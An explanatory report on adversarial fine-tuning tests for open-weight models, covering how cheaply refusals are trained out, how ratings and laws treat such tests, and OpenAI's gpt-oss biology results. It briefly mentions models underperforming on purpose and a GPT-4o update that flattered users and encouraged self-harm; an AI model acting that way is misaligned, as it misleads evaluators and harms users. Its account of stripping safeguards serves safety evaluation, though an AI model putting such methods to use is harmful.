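# Adversarial fine-tuning tests as a criterion for rating open-weight AI releases

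## What is an adversarial fine-tuning evaluation, and why would a rating ask for one?

An adversarial fine-tuning evaluation is a safety test for AI models. The evaluator trains a finished model further, as an attacker would, and then measures how much the altered model could help someone do something dangerous, such as make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The test matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. OpenAI ran one before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025 and called the training step malicious fine-tuning. Organisations that grade AI companies on safety have to decide whether to ask for such a test and what should count as evidence that a developer did it well.

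### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine what the model writes in response to an input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of options for sharing a model, from keeping it entirely within the company, to letting customers send requests to a copy on the company's own computers, to putting the weights online for anyone to download. People often call downloadable models "open source", but most such releases leave out the training code and data, so "open-weight" is more accurate.

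Developers cannot recall a model's weights once other people have downloaded them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts itself. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A hosting site can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but this doesn't remove the copies on other people's machines.

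The same freedom is why people want open weights. Researchers can study the model's internals, a clinic can run it without sending patient notes to another company, and developers can adapt it to languages that the large firms neglect.

Much of that adaptation happens through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies example requests paired with good answers, and the training process adjusts the weights until the model's answers resemble the ones supplied. In reinforcement learning, which needs no sample answers, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and the training process adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Either method takes far less computing power than building a comparable model from scratch.

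Developers use these methods to teach a model to refuse harmful requests and give no useful information in reply. This refusal behavior is stored in the weights. Companies that host their own models add protections outside the weights, such as filters that scan requests and answers, monitoring for abuse, and bans on abusive accounts. These protections run on the company's servers, so a person who downloads the weights gets none of them. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, but users can choose not to run it. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, says in its post *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that such filters still help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse.

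That leaves two protections built into the model file. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, and can keep hazardous material out of the training data from the start. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a joint document from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, treats the second as more durable, since nobody can reactivate a skill that a model never learned. However, the model can still use dangerous information that a user gives it.

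### Removing refusals and adding skill

An attacker who has the weights can try to remove the model's refusals or teach it dangerous skills it lacks. These two attacks differ greatly in cost.

Anti-refusal training makes a model stop declining harmful requests without teaching it anything new. According to the UK AI Security Institute, undoing current safeguards takes dozens of training examples and a few minutes. Researchers have designed defences against this, but Casper and colleagues report that when other teams attack them, the best hold for only several hundred steps of hostile training (each step is one small adjustment of the weights). Some models trained without hazardous data resist for thousands of steps, but even that many may take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars. Most attackers don't need to do the training themselves, because they can download a version that a skilled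 team has already made. Thousands of open-weight text models with their safeguards trained out are already in circulation.

Capability training aims to make the model better at a dangerous task, such as planning an attack on a network. The attacker needs material that teaches the skill, people who can tell good material from bad, and a lot of computing time. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the OpenAI paper on gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing, and noted that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has. They also pointed out that the skills are dual-use. Someone who fine-tunes a model to be a better biology or security assistant may unintentionally make it more useful to an attacker, which could leave the attacker with less training to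 do.

An evaluation can simulate either kind of training or both. Removing refusals shows what knowledge the model already contains. Adding capability training gives some idea of what a determined and well-funded group could build from the model.

### How a dangerous model can score zero

Suppose a developer tests two models with 100 questions about a hazardous kind of laboratory work. Model A refuses all 100 and scores zero. Model B tries every question and gets 12 right, so Model A looks like the safer release. Somebody then downloads both models and spends an afternoon training them not to refuse. Model B still scores 12, because it never refused, but Model A now scores 70. Model A's weights already contained the knowledge needed to answer those 70 questions, and the first test didn't measure it because the model refused to answer.

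Something close to this happened with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues report that the released model scored 0.0 on a biology test with long written answers because it refused to answer, and that further training raised its score above the human expert baseline on that test.

Evaluators get around the problem by testing a helpful-only model, a version that does not refuse. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should publish results for both this version and the one with its safeguards on. They reason that if a model has dangerous abilities but refuses reliably, a company might offer it through its own servers, with restrictions, but should not release the weights. A model with no dangerous abilities may be safe to release either way, even if it refuses poorly. The decision to release weights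 therefore depends almost entirely on what the model can do without refusals.

### Measuring what the altered model can do

Removing a model's refusals does not guarantee that it performs at its best. Drawing out its full ability is called elicitation, and evaluators do it through training, tools such as a web browser, better prompts and repeated attempts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises evaluators in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) to match their effort to what the relevant attackers could realistically manage. They should also check that a low score comes from a lack of ability rather than from refusals or deliberate underperformance, according to the same report.

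If the evaluator trains the model clumsily or gives it no tools, the score comes out reassuringly low, and nobody can tell from the score alone whether the model was harmless or the test was poor. Bowen and colleagues note that evaluators cannot always draw out everything a model can do, so any measured score is a lower bound, and a better attacker might go higher. Tse and colleagues describe simulated tampering as a way to get a tighter upper bound on what a model could do in the wrong hands. It does give a closer estimate than sending the released model questions and reading its answers, but not a strict upper bound.

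Evaluators can't have a model help build a real weapon to see whether it works, so they rely on proxy evaluations, harmless tests that stand in for the dangerous task. In biology, the model might have to find errors in ordinary laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, it often has to complete a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves breaking into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that such exercises cover only part of a real attack. Proxies also leave out obstacles unrelated to AI, such as obtaining restricted materials, so they can either understate or overstate the danger.

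A developer needs a threshold to turn a score into a decision. Many developers have set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger safeguards or stop a release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the evaluation organisation METR, lists them among the standard parts of company policy. For instance, OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology describes a model that could give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

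A threshold of this kind mostly concerns absolute risk, the total danger a model poses. Developers of open-weight models often argue instead from marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. A very capable model can pose a high absolute risk but little marginal risk if an equally capable one is already free to download. Bengio and colleagues accept marginal risk as one way to judge a release but warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable at the time, can add up to a large one over many releases.

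### Three questions that people confuse

An adversarial fine-tuning evaluation tests whether a model's safeguards survive tampering. Researchers attack the safeguards and record how much training it takes to break them. The safeguards of most current models do not survive these attacks.

Models differ a great deal in what they are capable of once their safeguards are gone.

Did the developer check before release? This one is about the developer's conduct.

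The answers can differ for the same model. A weak model may be fine to publish even if its refusals can be removed in five minutes. A developer that reports that its model's refusals are hard to remove has not disclosed what the model can do without them. A developer can also run an excellent test, get an alarming result, and release the model anyway, in which case it deserves credit for the testing but not for the decision to release.

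A criterion, meaning one scored item in a safety rating, would assess whether the developer checked what the model can do after adversarial fine-tuning. Most of the evidence would be the fine-tuned model's capability scores and the evaluators' account of how they produced them. Durability tests are useful background but cannot replace this evidence.

A check has to happen before the release to influence the decision to release. At that point, only the developer and those it gives access have the weights. Once the weights are public, a rater or other outsider can attack the model without relying on the developer's account, and the results are valuable, but nobody can take the weights back by then.

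Several expert groups now treat the check as a basic requirement. The UK AI Security Institute calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step for open-weight releases", and Tse and colleagues call it necessary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes analyzing harms under malicious fine-tuning a requirement of worst-case risk assessment. But the circle of experts is fairly small, so their agreement carries less weight than the number of documents suggests. Stephen Casper of MIT, for example, led one of the papers above, is an author of the *International AI Safety Report*, and commented on the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework.

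In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running an adversarial fine-tuning test before release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models from 2025 to April 2026 against four evaluation practices it proposes. One family met all four, and most met none. Meanwhile, open-weight models have become more capable. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic had released in February.

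### What a safety rating is, and what it could ask for

A safety rating grades AI developers on how they handle risk. A prominent example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute has published about every six months since mid-2025. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F, using evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. At least five of the nine (OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai) have released open-weight models.

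Ratings reach both journalists and the companies being rated. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first with only a C+ and that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Index also gives each company a list of changes that would raise its grade with fairly modest effort. A new criterion on adversarial fine-tuning would also give developers a reason to run a test that few of them had reported.

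A rating item for adversarial fine-tuning tests would also give developers a reason to run a bad one. If the item requires only that a test took place, a developer can satisfy it with an hour of anti-refusal training and an easy quiz. A rater who wants to rule that out needs four kinds of evidence. The first is the attacker budget, which is the money, computing power, data, skill and time that the test assumes an attacker has. A small budget can make almost any model look safe. The second is evidence on elicitation, which shows whether the evaluators used that budget competently. The third is outside review, in which people with no stake in the release examine the method. The fourth is disclosure, which is the hardest to settle because the details that would let a reader judge the attack may also help someone carry it out.

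## What do current ratings, laws and industry frameworks ask for?

Several ratings and rules come close to requiring an adversarial fine-tuning evaluation, but a developer can satisfy most of them without running one. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), published in July 2025, the week before OpenAI released gpt-oss, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights. One company could publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another considered too dangerous to release.

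### Three indicators in the AI Safety Index

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has three indicators that bear on the subject.

The indicator "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning" measures whether a company has safeguards that stop fine-tuning from removing a model's built-in safety measures. The Institute distinguishes fine-tuning on the company's own platform, where its core filters stay active, from a full release of weights, where only tamper-resistant controls could protect the built-in measures. The indicator belongs to the Current Harms domain, along with benchmark scores, watermarking and user privacy.

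"Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations", in the Risk Assessment domain, measures how clearly a company explains the techniques it used to bring out a model's full abilities. The Institute lists fine-tuning among these techniques, along with tools, prompt engineering and extra computing time per answer. A company could therefore get credit for describing an adversarial fine-tuning test, but it could also get credit without doing any fine-tuning if it clearly explained its prompts and tools.

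"Independent Review of Safety Evaluations", also in Risk Assessment, measures whether a company commissions outside experts to verify its dangerous-capability tests and judge their quality. The Institute looks at who the reviewers were, their conflicts of interest, their access to data and logs, and whether their findings were published unredacted. It reasons that developers control both the design and the disclosure of these tests, which gives them an incentive to choose lenient conditions.

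Every company in the Index except Anthropic has released the weights of at least one model. The table gives the July 2026 entries for the other eight.

| Company | Flagship tested | Weights released | Tamper-resistant safeguards | Elicitation reported for the flagship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss, gpt-oss-safeguard | No statement | Repeated attempts, tools, reduced-refusal versions, open-ended probing |
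| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma family | No statement | Extra computing time, tools, multi-turn prompting |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Llama family | None | Repeated attempts, tools, helpful-only versions |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | Grok 1 | None | Helpful-only versions |
| DeepSeek | V4 | Frontier models | None | "Not Mentioned" |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | GLM-5 | None | "Not Mentioned" |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | Other Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 models | None | "Not Mentioned" |
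| Mistral | Large 3 | Frontier models | None | "Not Mentioned" |

For independent review, the entry is "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies.

Three of the eight companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, publish the weights of their flagship models. The elicitation entry matters most for these three, but none of them has described any elicitation. The companies that do describe it mostly report helpful-only or reduced-refusal versions, and no entry mentions capability training. This omission is easier to excuse for a closed flagship, because an attacker would have to steal the weights before training them freely.

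### Why OpenAI's test earned no credit

The fine-tuning indicator covers how well safeguards hold up. It does not account for a developer that accepts its safeguards will fail and measures what an attacker could do afterwards.

The treatment of gpt-oss shows the effect. The Summer 2025 edition came out before the release, and its Future of Life Institute entry for OpenAI covers only fine-tuning on OpenAI's own platform. By the Winter 2025 edition, OpenAI had released gpt-oss and published the results of its adversarial fine-tuning test. The entry in that edition notes the release of the two "non-frontier" models and adds "No tamper-resistant safeguards", the same words used for DeepSeek and Z.ai, but doesn't mention the test. The July 2026 entry drops those words and says that the gpt-oss-safeguard models support custom safety policies, but it still doesn't mention the test.

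OpenAI could not make up for this in the Risk Assessment domain, because that domain covers each company's current flagship model. The reviewers had evidence on GPT-5 in winter and on GPT-5.5 the following summer.

The same rule affects outside review. OpenAI says it invited third parties to assess its fine-tuning method because repeating the training would have taken a lot of resources. One of them, METR (2025), published its review in October with 17 recommendations, which had gone to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI had narrowly limited the review's scope, but it is still the kind of evidence that the independent review indicator describes. In December, the Future of Life Institute entered "Not Mentioned" for OpenAI and the other seven companies then in the Index. The review may have come out too late to be considered for that edition, but the July 2026 entry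 is the same.

Rating flagships works badly for open weights. At OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Alibaba Cloud, the open models are not the flagship, so the Risk Assessment evidence does not cover them, even though these less capable models may be the ones an attacker can retrain at home. There are still reasonable grounds for rating flagships, since they are usually a company's most capable models and picking one per company keeps the comparison manageable.

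The grading method further weakens any single indicator. The seven panellists grade each company by domain, and the Future of Life Institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so a panellist could give a fine-tuning test a great deal of weight or none. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for Risk Assessment in July 2026, while DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral received an F. Those grades cover everything from bug bounties to trials with human volunteers, so a reader can't tell from them how a company tests its open models.

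The Current Harms domain includes reasons both for and against releasing weights. The fine-tuning indicator treats a full release as a way for attackers to remove safety measures. The privacy indicator covers whether users can run a company's best model on their own machines, which open weights allow. Both points are fair, but neither shows whether the developer checked what it was releasing.

The Institute also depends on what companies disclose, and only five of the nine answered its survey in 2026. It acknowledges that it can't verify their claims and that it's hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. A developer that ran a thorough test but kept it secret would get the same entry as one that ran no test.

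### Other ratings

SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, rates companies' safety frameworks, the published policies that describe how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks for SaferAI against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

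SaferAI scores written commitments, so a completed test like OpenAI's does not count by itself. Such a rating could at most reward a promise to run one. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they record whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is, and they warn that companies may not do what their documents say. They also found that companies often use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions. A developer that promised to fine-tune a model "as appropriate" before release could still skip the test.

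A rating of frameworks also can't cover a company that hasn't published one. According to the Future of Life Institute, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still hadn't done so in July 2026. The Safety Frameworks domain of the Institute's Index has the same limitation because it uses SaferAI's indicators.

Two other projects are of little help for recent releases. AI Lab Watch, run by Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluates how leading companies work to avert catastrophic risks, but according to the Institute it was last updated in September 2025, about six weeks after the gpt-oss release and before METR published its review. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose about their models. The Institute cites the October 2023 and May 2024 editions, both older than gpt-oss.

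### The EU Code of Practice

The strongest legal text on elicitation is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The relevant part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the duties would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might exceed this threshold within a few years.

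Tse and colleagues note that the Code's evaluation duties also apply to systemic-risk models whose weights are published under open licences.

Under Appendix 3.2 of the Code, signatories agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation techniques that make them less likely to underestimate a model, such as giving it more computing time, adding tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. At a minimum, they must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the risk scenario under study.

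What that minimum requires depends on how a company releases its model. If the company hosts the model, many of the people who might misuse it can only write prompts, so an evaluator can match them by writing good prompts. If the company publishes the weights, a misuse actor can train the model, so an evaluator who only writes prompts has not matched that actor. On this reading, Appendix 3.2 requires adversarial fine-tuning for a dangerous open-weight model.

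The Code doesn't state that conclusion, however. It gives fine-tuning only as an example, and developers write the risk scenarios themselves, so how strict the rule is depends on the attacker they assume. A signatory could assume an attacker with no training skills and test the model against that attacker.

Appendix 3.3 covers tests of safeguards, including under "fine-tuning attacks". The required depth of testing depends on how much the developer relies on the safeguards to judge the risk acceptable. A developer that called its open model safe because it refuses harmful requests would have to attack those refusals. If it instead argued that the model lacks dangerous skills, it would have little to do under this appendix, and Appendix 3.2 would govern the quality of its evidence.

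Some of the practical terms are useful for a rater:

- The full risk assessment has to happen before the model goes on the EU market.
- Evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, where appropriate.
- They need enough computing power and staff, and enough time to do the work competently. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

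The Code also calls for independent external evaluators unless the developer searches for qualified ones and fails to appoint any, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. To use the second exception, the developer must show that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The developer must also be unaware of any difference in abilities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

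An open-weight developer could hardly use its own hosted model as the reference, because the hosted model's filters don't come with the weights. An older open-weight model might qualify, since the reference can be a model that went on the market before the Code appeared, provided the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Those conditions don't require anyone to have tried fine-tuning the older model for harm. A developer could therefore avoid external evaluation by comparing its new model with one whose worst-case risks nobody had measured.

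Signing the Code also doesn't guarantee that the public will see a test. Özcan and colleagues cited a report in July 2025 that Mistral had committed to the Code. A year later, the Index still listed elicitation as "Not Mentioned" for Mistral Large 3. Signatories report their measures to the EU's AI Office, so Mistral may have done unpublished work, but a rater who relies on public documents can't credit it.

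### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 place duties on "large frontier developers". A statute's duties do not apply to a company outside its definition of that term, even if the company publishes capable weights.

According to the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets, the three laws all require a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments the developer carried out under its own safety framework, give their results, and describe how far third-party evaluators were involved.

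What this means for open weights depends largely on the developer's own safety framework. If the framework promises to fine-tune every open-weight model adversarially before release, the developer would have to summarise that assessment and its results. In California, it could also be fined for breaking the promise, since SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation of a company's own framework. Stelling and colleagues caution that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

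Suppose the developer promises in its framework only to test models as released. It could then satisfy the reporting rule by reporting those tests accurately. The rule does not mention fine-tuning, set a minimum level of elicitation or treat open weights separately. Because it makes a developer's promises riskier to break, it also gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less.

Illinois goes further by requiring an outside audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. According to the Future of Life Institute, the auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety and receives unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the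 Act. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company has to post a summary and a redacted copy.

Such an auditor could confirm that a test promised in the framework took place, which would be valuable to a rater. But the audit concerns compliance with the framework duties, and a company can keep a vague promise to "conduct fine-tuning" by running a weak attack. A yearly audit may also come months after a release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights.

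### China and the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Several leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and their main obligations don't come from US state laws or the voluntary European code. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported finding no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addresses frontier AI risks or specifies how to assess them. A draft Shanghai standard lists dangerous abilities such as helping to develop biological weapons, but its detailed requirements cover only cyberattacks. Shenzhen requires high-risk AI applications to be assessed in advance but doesn't state which risks to assess. Its regulation doesn't apply to models from Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba, because those companies are based elsewhere.

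The November 2026 framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai is much more direct than any of these texts. Tse and colleagues wrote it as a companion to a general risk management framework that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab published in July. Many of that earlier framework's procedures assume that a developer can restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a release. The new framework replaces those procedures for open-weight models near the frontier.

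Its central instruction is to assess what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights through fine-tuning, rather than what the model can do as released. It calls worst-case capability evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". Auditors should have full access to the weights and the model's internal states, since an attacker would have the same access. Developers should repeat the affected tests after a material change in the training data, the training method, the model's tools or the release method.

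Tse and colleagues recommend a full, unrestricted release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and versions that someone might maliciously fine-tune later. They describe four tiers of attacker and call for closer scrutiny of more capable models, but they set no minimum for how hard the evaluator has to train the model.

The framework is voluntary guidance and, by its own description, does not offer definitive answers. It matters for a rating mainly because three of its eight named contributors work at Z.ai, a developer that publishes the weights of its most capable models. Other open-weight developers will find it harder to argue that only people outside the industry want this test. A rater can also ask Z.ai for evidence that it meets the standard it helped write.

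Z.ai co-wrote the framework, so it has an interest in a standard that it can easily meet, and its co-authorship does not show that it has run the test. Earlier in 2026, Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no external safety testing before release. The framework presents the later GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release, in which vetted security partners evaluated the model first and Z.ai published the weights after safety evaluations were complete. The framework does not specify whether those evaluations included adversarial fine-tuning.

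## What did OpenAI do and find before releasing gpt-oss?

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to test how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it in biology and cybersecurity. It published the results on 5 August 2025, when it launched the models. Wallace and colleagues describe the training and scores in a research paper, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the general safety document for the release, adds details about the tests. Fine-tuning made gpt-oss much better at answering questions about biological threats, mostly because the model stopped refusing them, but made little difference to its hacking ability. OpenAI concluded in the model card that gpt-oss stayed below its "High" threshold in both areas.

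OpenAI fine-tuned only gpt-oss-120b, the larger and more capable of the two gpt-oss models. It has about 117 billion weights but fits on a single high-end graphics processor. OpenAI started from a near-final checkpoint, a version saved shortly before the end of training. Wallace and colleagues say this checkpoint's abilities are similar to the released model's, but they warn that their scores aren't exactly comparable with those in the model card, which come from the released model.

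### The simulated attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined a group with technical expertise, a good knowledge of machine learning, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The group can collect its own data on dangerous tasks. It can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, which took OpenAI 2.1 million hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips, but it can do a lot of further training on a finished one.

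OpenAI simulated this attacker using the reinforcement learning system it uses for its own reasoning models, along with the most effective techniques it had. The seven-figure budget is what the imagined attacker could spend, not what OpenAI spent. OpenAI left estimates of the attacker's costs for later work. Whether this attacker was strong enough is debatable, but it was far better equipped than the hobbyists who remove refusals from downloaded models.

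The first attack was anti-refusal training, in which OpenAI used an extra stage of reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals of such requests fell to nearly 0%. Clumsy anti-refusal training can damage a model's general ability, so OpenAI also checked the model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score held up after OpenAI adjusted the training settings.

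The second attack was capability training, which OpenAI ran separately for biology and cybersecurity, producing two specialised models. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks, so Wallace and colleagues expected targeted improvements in the two areas rather than dramatic changes.

### Training the biology model

The biology training combined a web browser with specialist data. The model could already browse, but OpenAI trained it to do so better, having found in earlier work that browsing substantially raised scores on tests of biological risk. During training, the model alternated between reasoning, searching and reading what it found.

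The data came from several places:

- public question sets on biology and chemistry, including questions about laboratory protocols and about cloning DNA
- OpenAI's own data sets, one of which it had made with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents
- laboratory protocols from the internet into which OpenAI's o3 model had inserted errors, so that gpt-oss could practise finding them
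- the browsing tasks that OpenAI had used to train Deep Research, its web research product
- the material from the anti-refusal training.

OpenAI made the protocols with errors because, in early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at debugging protocols. OpenAI trained that skill directly, as an attacker who wanted a working weapon would also have to do.

OpenAI then measured the result with four main tests. Most of the questions are harmless in themselves, and Gryphon Free Response was the only test on which the model refused many questions.

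**Gryphon Free Response** requires long written answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. An AI model grades the answers against detailed marking guides. According to OpenAI, human experts score roughly 20%.

**Tacit Knowledge** is a multiple-choice test of things people usually learn in a laboratory or from colleagues rather than from published papers. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific wrote it and never published it, so the model can't have seen the answers in training. Choosing the answer that most experts gave to each question scores 80%. An individual expert at the 80th percentile scores 63%.

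**ProtocolQA** has 108 questions in which a published laboratory protocol contains a serious error. The model reads what went wrong in the experiment and has to explain how to fix it. Nineteen scientists with PhDs took the test for comparison, and their median score was 42%. The expert baseline is 54%, which OpenAI calls the consensus score in the model card and Wallace and colleagues call the 80th percentile.

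**TroubleshootingBench**, a new test, uses 52 protocols that scientists had carried out themselves and that aren't online in the same form. Its questions cover mistakes in hands-on steps, such as breaking up a tissue sample. Twelve other experts took the test, and their 80th percentile score was 36.4%.

The last two tests are similar, but ProtocolQA is based on published protocols that a model may have read in training or could look up. OpenAI blocked certain websites during that test. OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols aren't online, partly in response to outside reviewers.

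### The biology scores

Wallace and colleagues reported results for gpt-oss at each stage of the attack, which shows roughly how much each step contributed. They compared gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI hosts itself and had judged to be below High, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | Troubleshooting-Bench |
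|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss before fine-tuning | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| with anti-refusal training | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| and a web browser | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| and extra biology data | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3, helpful-only, with browser | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
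| Human expert baseline | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The largest change by far was on Gryphon Free Response, where anti-refusal training alone raised the score from 0.0 to 62.5, about three times the expert baseline. Even an attacker with very little money could therefore get most of this gain.

The browser accounts for most of the improvement on Tacit Knowledge, where it added 8.4 points. The extra biology data added 4.6 points on Gryphon Free Response and less than 3 on each of the other tests.

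The whole attack raised scores only slightly on the two protocol tests. ProtocolQA rose by 1.7 points, or about two more correct answers out of 108, and TroubleshootingBench rose by 2.7 points. The fine-tuned model still scored far below the experts on both, even though OpenAI had made training data specifically for this weakness. Anti-refusal training lowered the ProtocolQA score by four points before the later steps made up the loss. That drop could be chance, or the training may have slightly harmed the model.

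The fine-tuned model scored slightly below o3 on the first two tests and much further below it on the protocol tests. On Tacit Knowledge, Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss beat o3 by one point, but it is 1.2 points behind in the table, and OpenAI also ranks o3 first in the model card. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

Among the open-weight models, gpt-oss was generally the strongest after fine-tuning. It was clearly ahead on TroubleshootingBench, where even before fine-tuning it beat its rivals by a statistically significant margin. It was slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA and about level with Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge. On Gryphon Free Response, the differences among the four open-weight models were within the margin of error. The rivals refused some of those questions too, so OpenAI used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into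 answering, and also discarded refusals and asked again.

OpenAI also tried using more computing power on each question by having several copies of the model answer independently and taking the most common answer. Adding more copies did not improve the score on Tacit Knowledge, the multiple-choice test for which OpenAI reported results.

### SecureBio's tests

OpenAI wrote or adapted most of the tests above. It also ran four more with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology. These covered practical knowledge for working with particular pathogens, basic methods of molecular biology, troubleshooting in virology, and expertise that only a few specialists have.

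On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing, but the gaps varied by test. Wallace and colleagues report that gpt-oss scored 53.6% on the pathogen test, compared with 49.0% for o3 and 50.6% for DeepSeek with browsing. On molecular biology, gpt-oss scored 48.8%, o3 47.5% and DeepSeek 44.3%. On the test of rare expertise, o3 led with 54.8%, compared with 47.9% for gpt-oss and 43.1% for DeepSeek.

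These results are less reassuring than OpenAI's own tests, where gpt-oss at best matched o3. An attacker with the fine-tuned weights would have had a model that matched or beat o3 on some kinds of biological knowledge, and no company would have been monitoring how they used it.

The extra biology data did not help here. Compared with the version that had only anti-refusal training and a browser, the final model scored 0.6 points lower on the pathogen test, 0.3 higher on molecular biology and 1.7 lower on rare expertise. Differences this small may be noise. The gains on OpenAI's tests may partly reflect training data that resembled those tests. For example, OpenAI had worked with Gryphon Scientific on both a training set and two of the tests. Better data might also have raised scores on SecureBio's questions.

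The comparison with DeepSeek is also approximate. OpenAI tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that appeared to run on a DeepSeek R1 model with web access, instead of building its own browsing version of R1-0528. OpenAI acknowledges that the browsing setup introduced some uncertainty. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out too late for SecureBio to include.

SecureBio's assessment included question sets, longer biological design problems, agentic tasks, and attempts by people to get dangerous help from the model. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than R1-0528 without fine-tuning but was less reliable and went into less depth than o3. This fits the other results, in which gpt-oss came close to o3 on knowledge questions but fell behind on tasks that required working through a problem.

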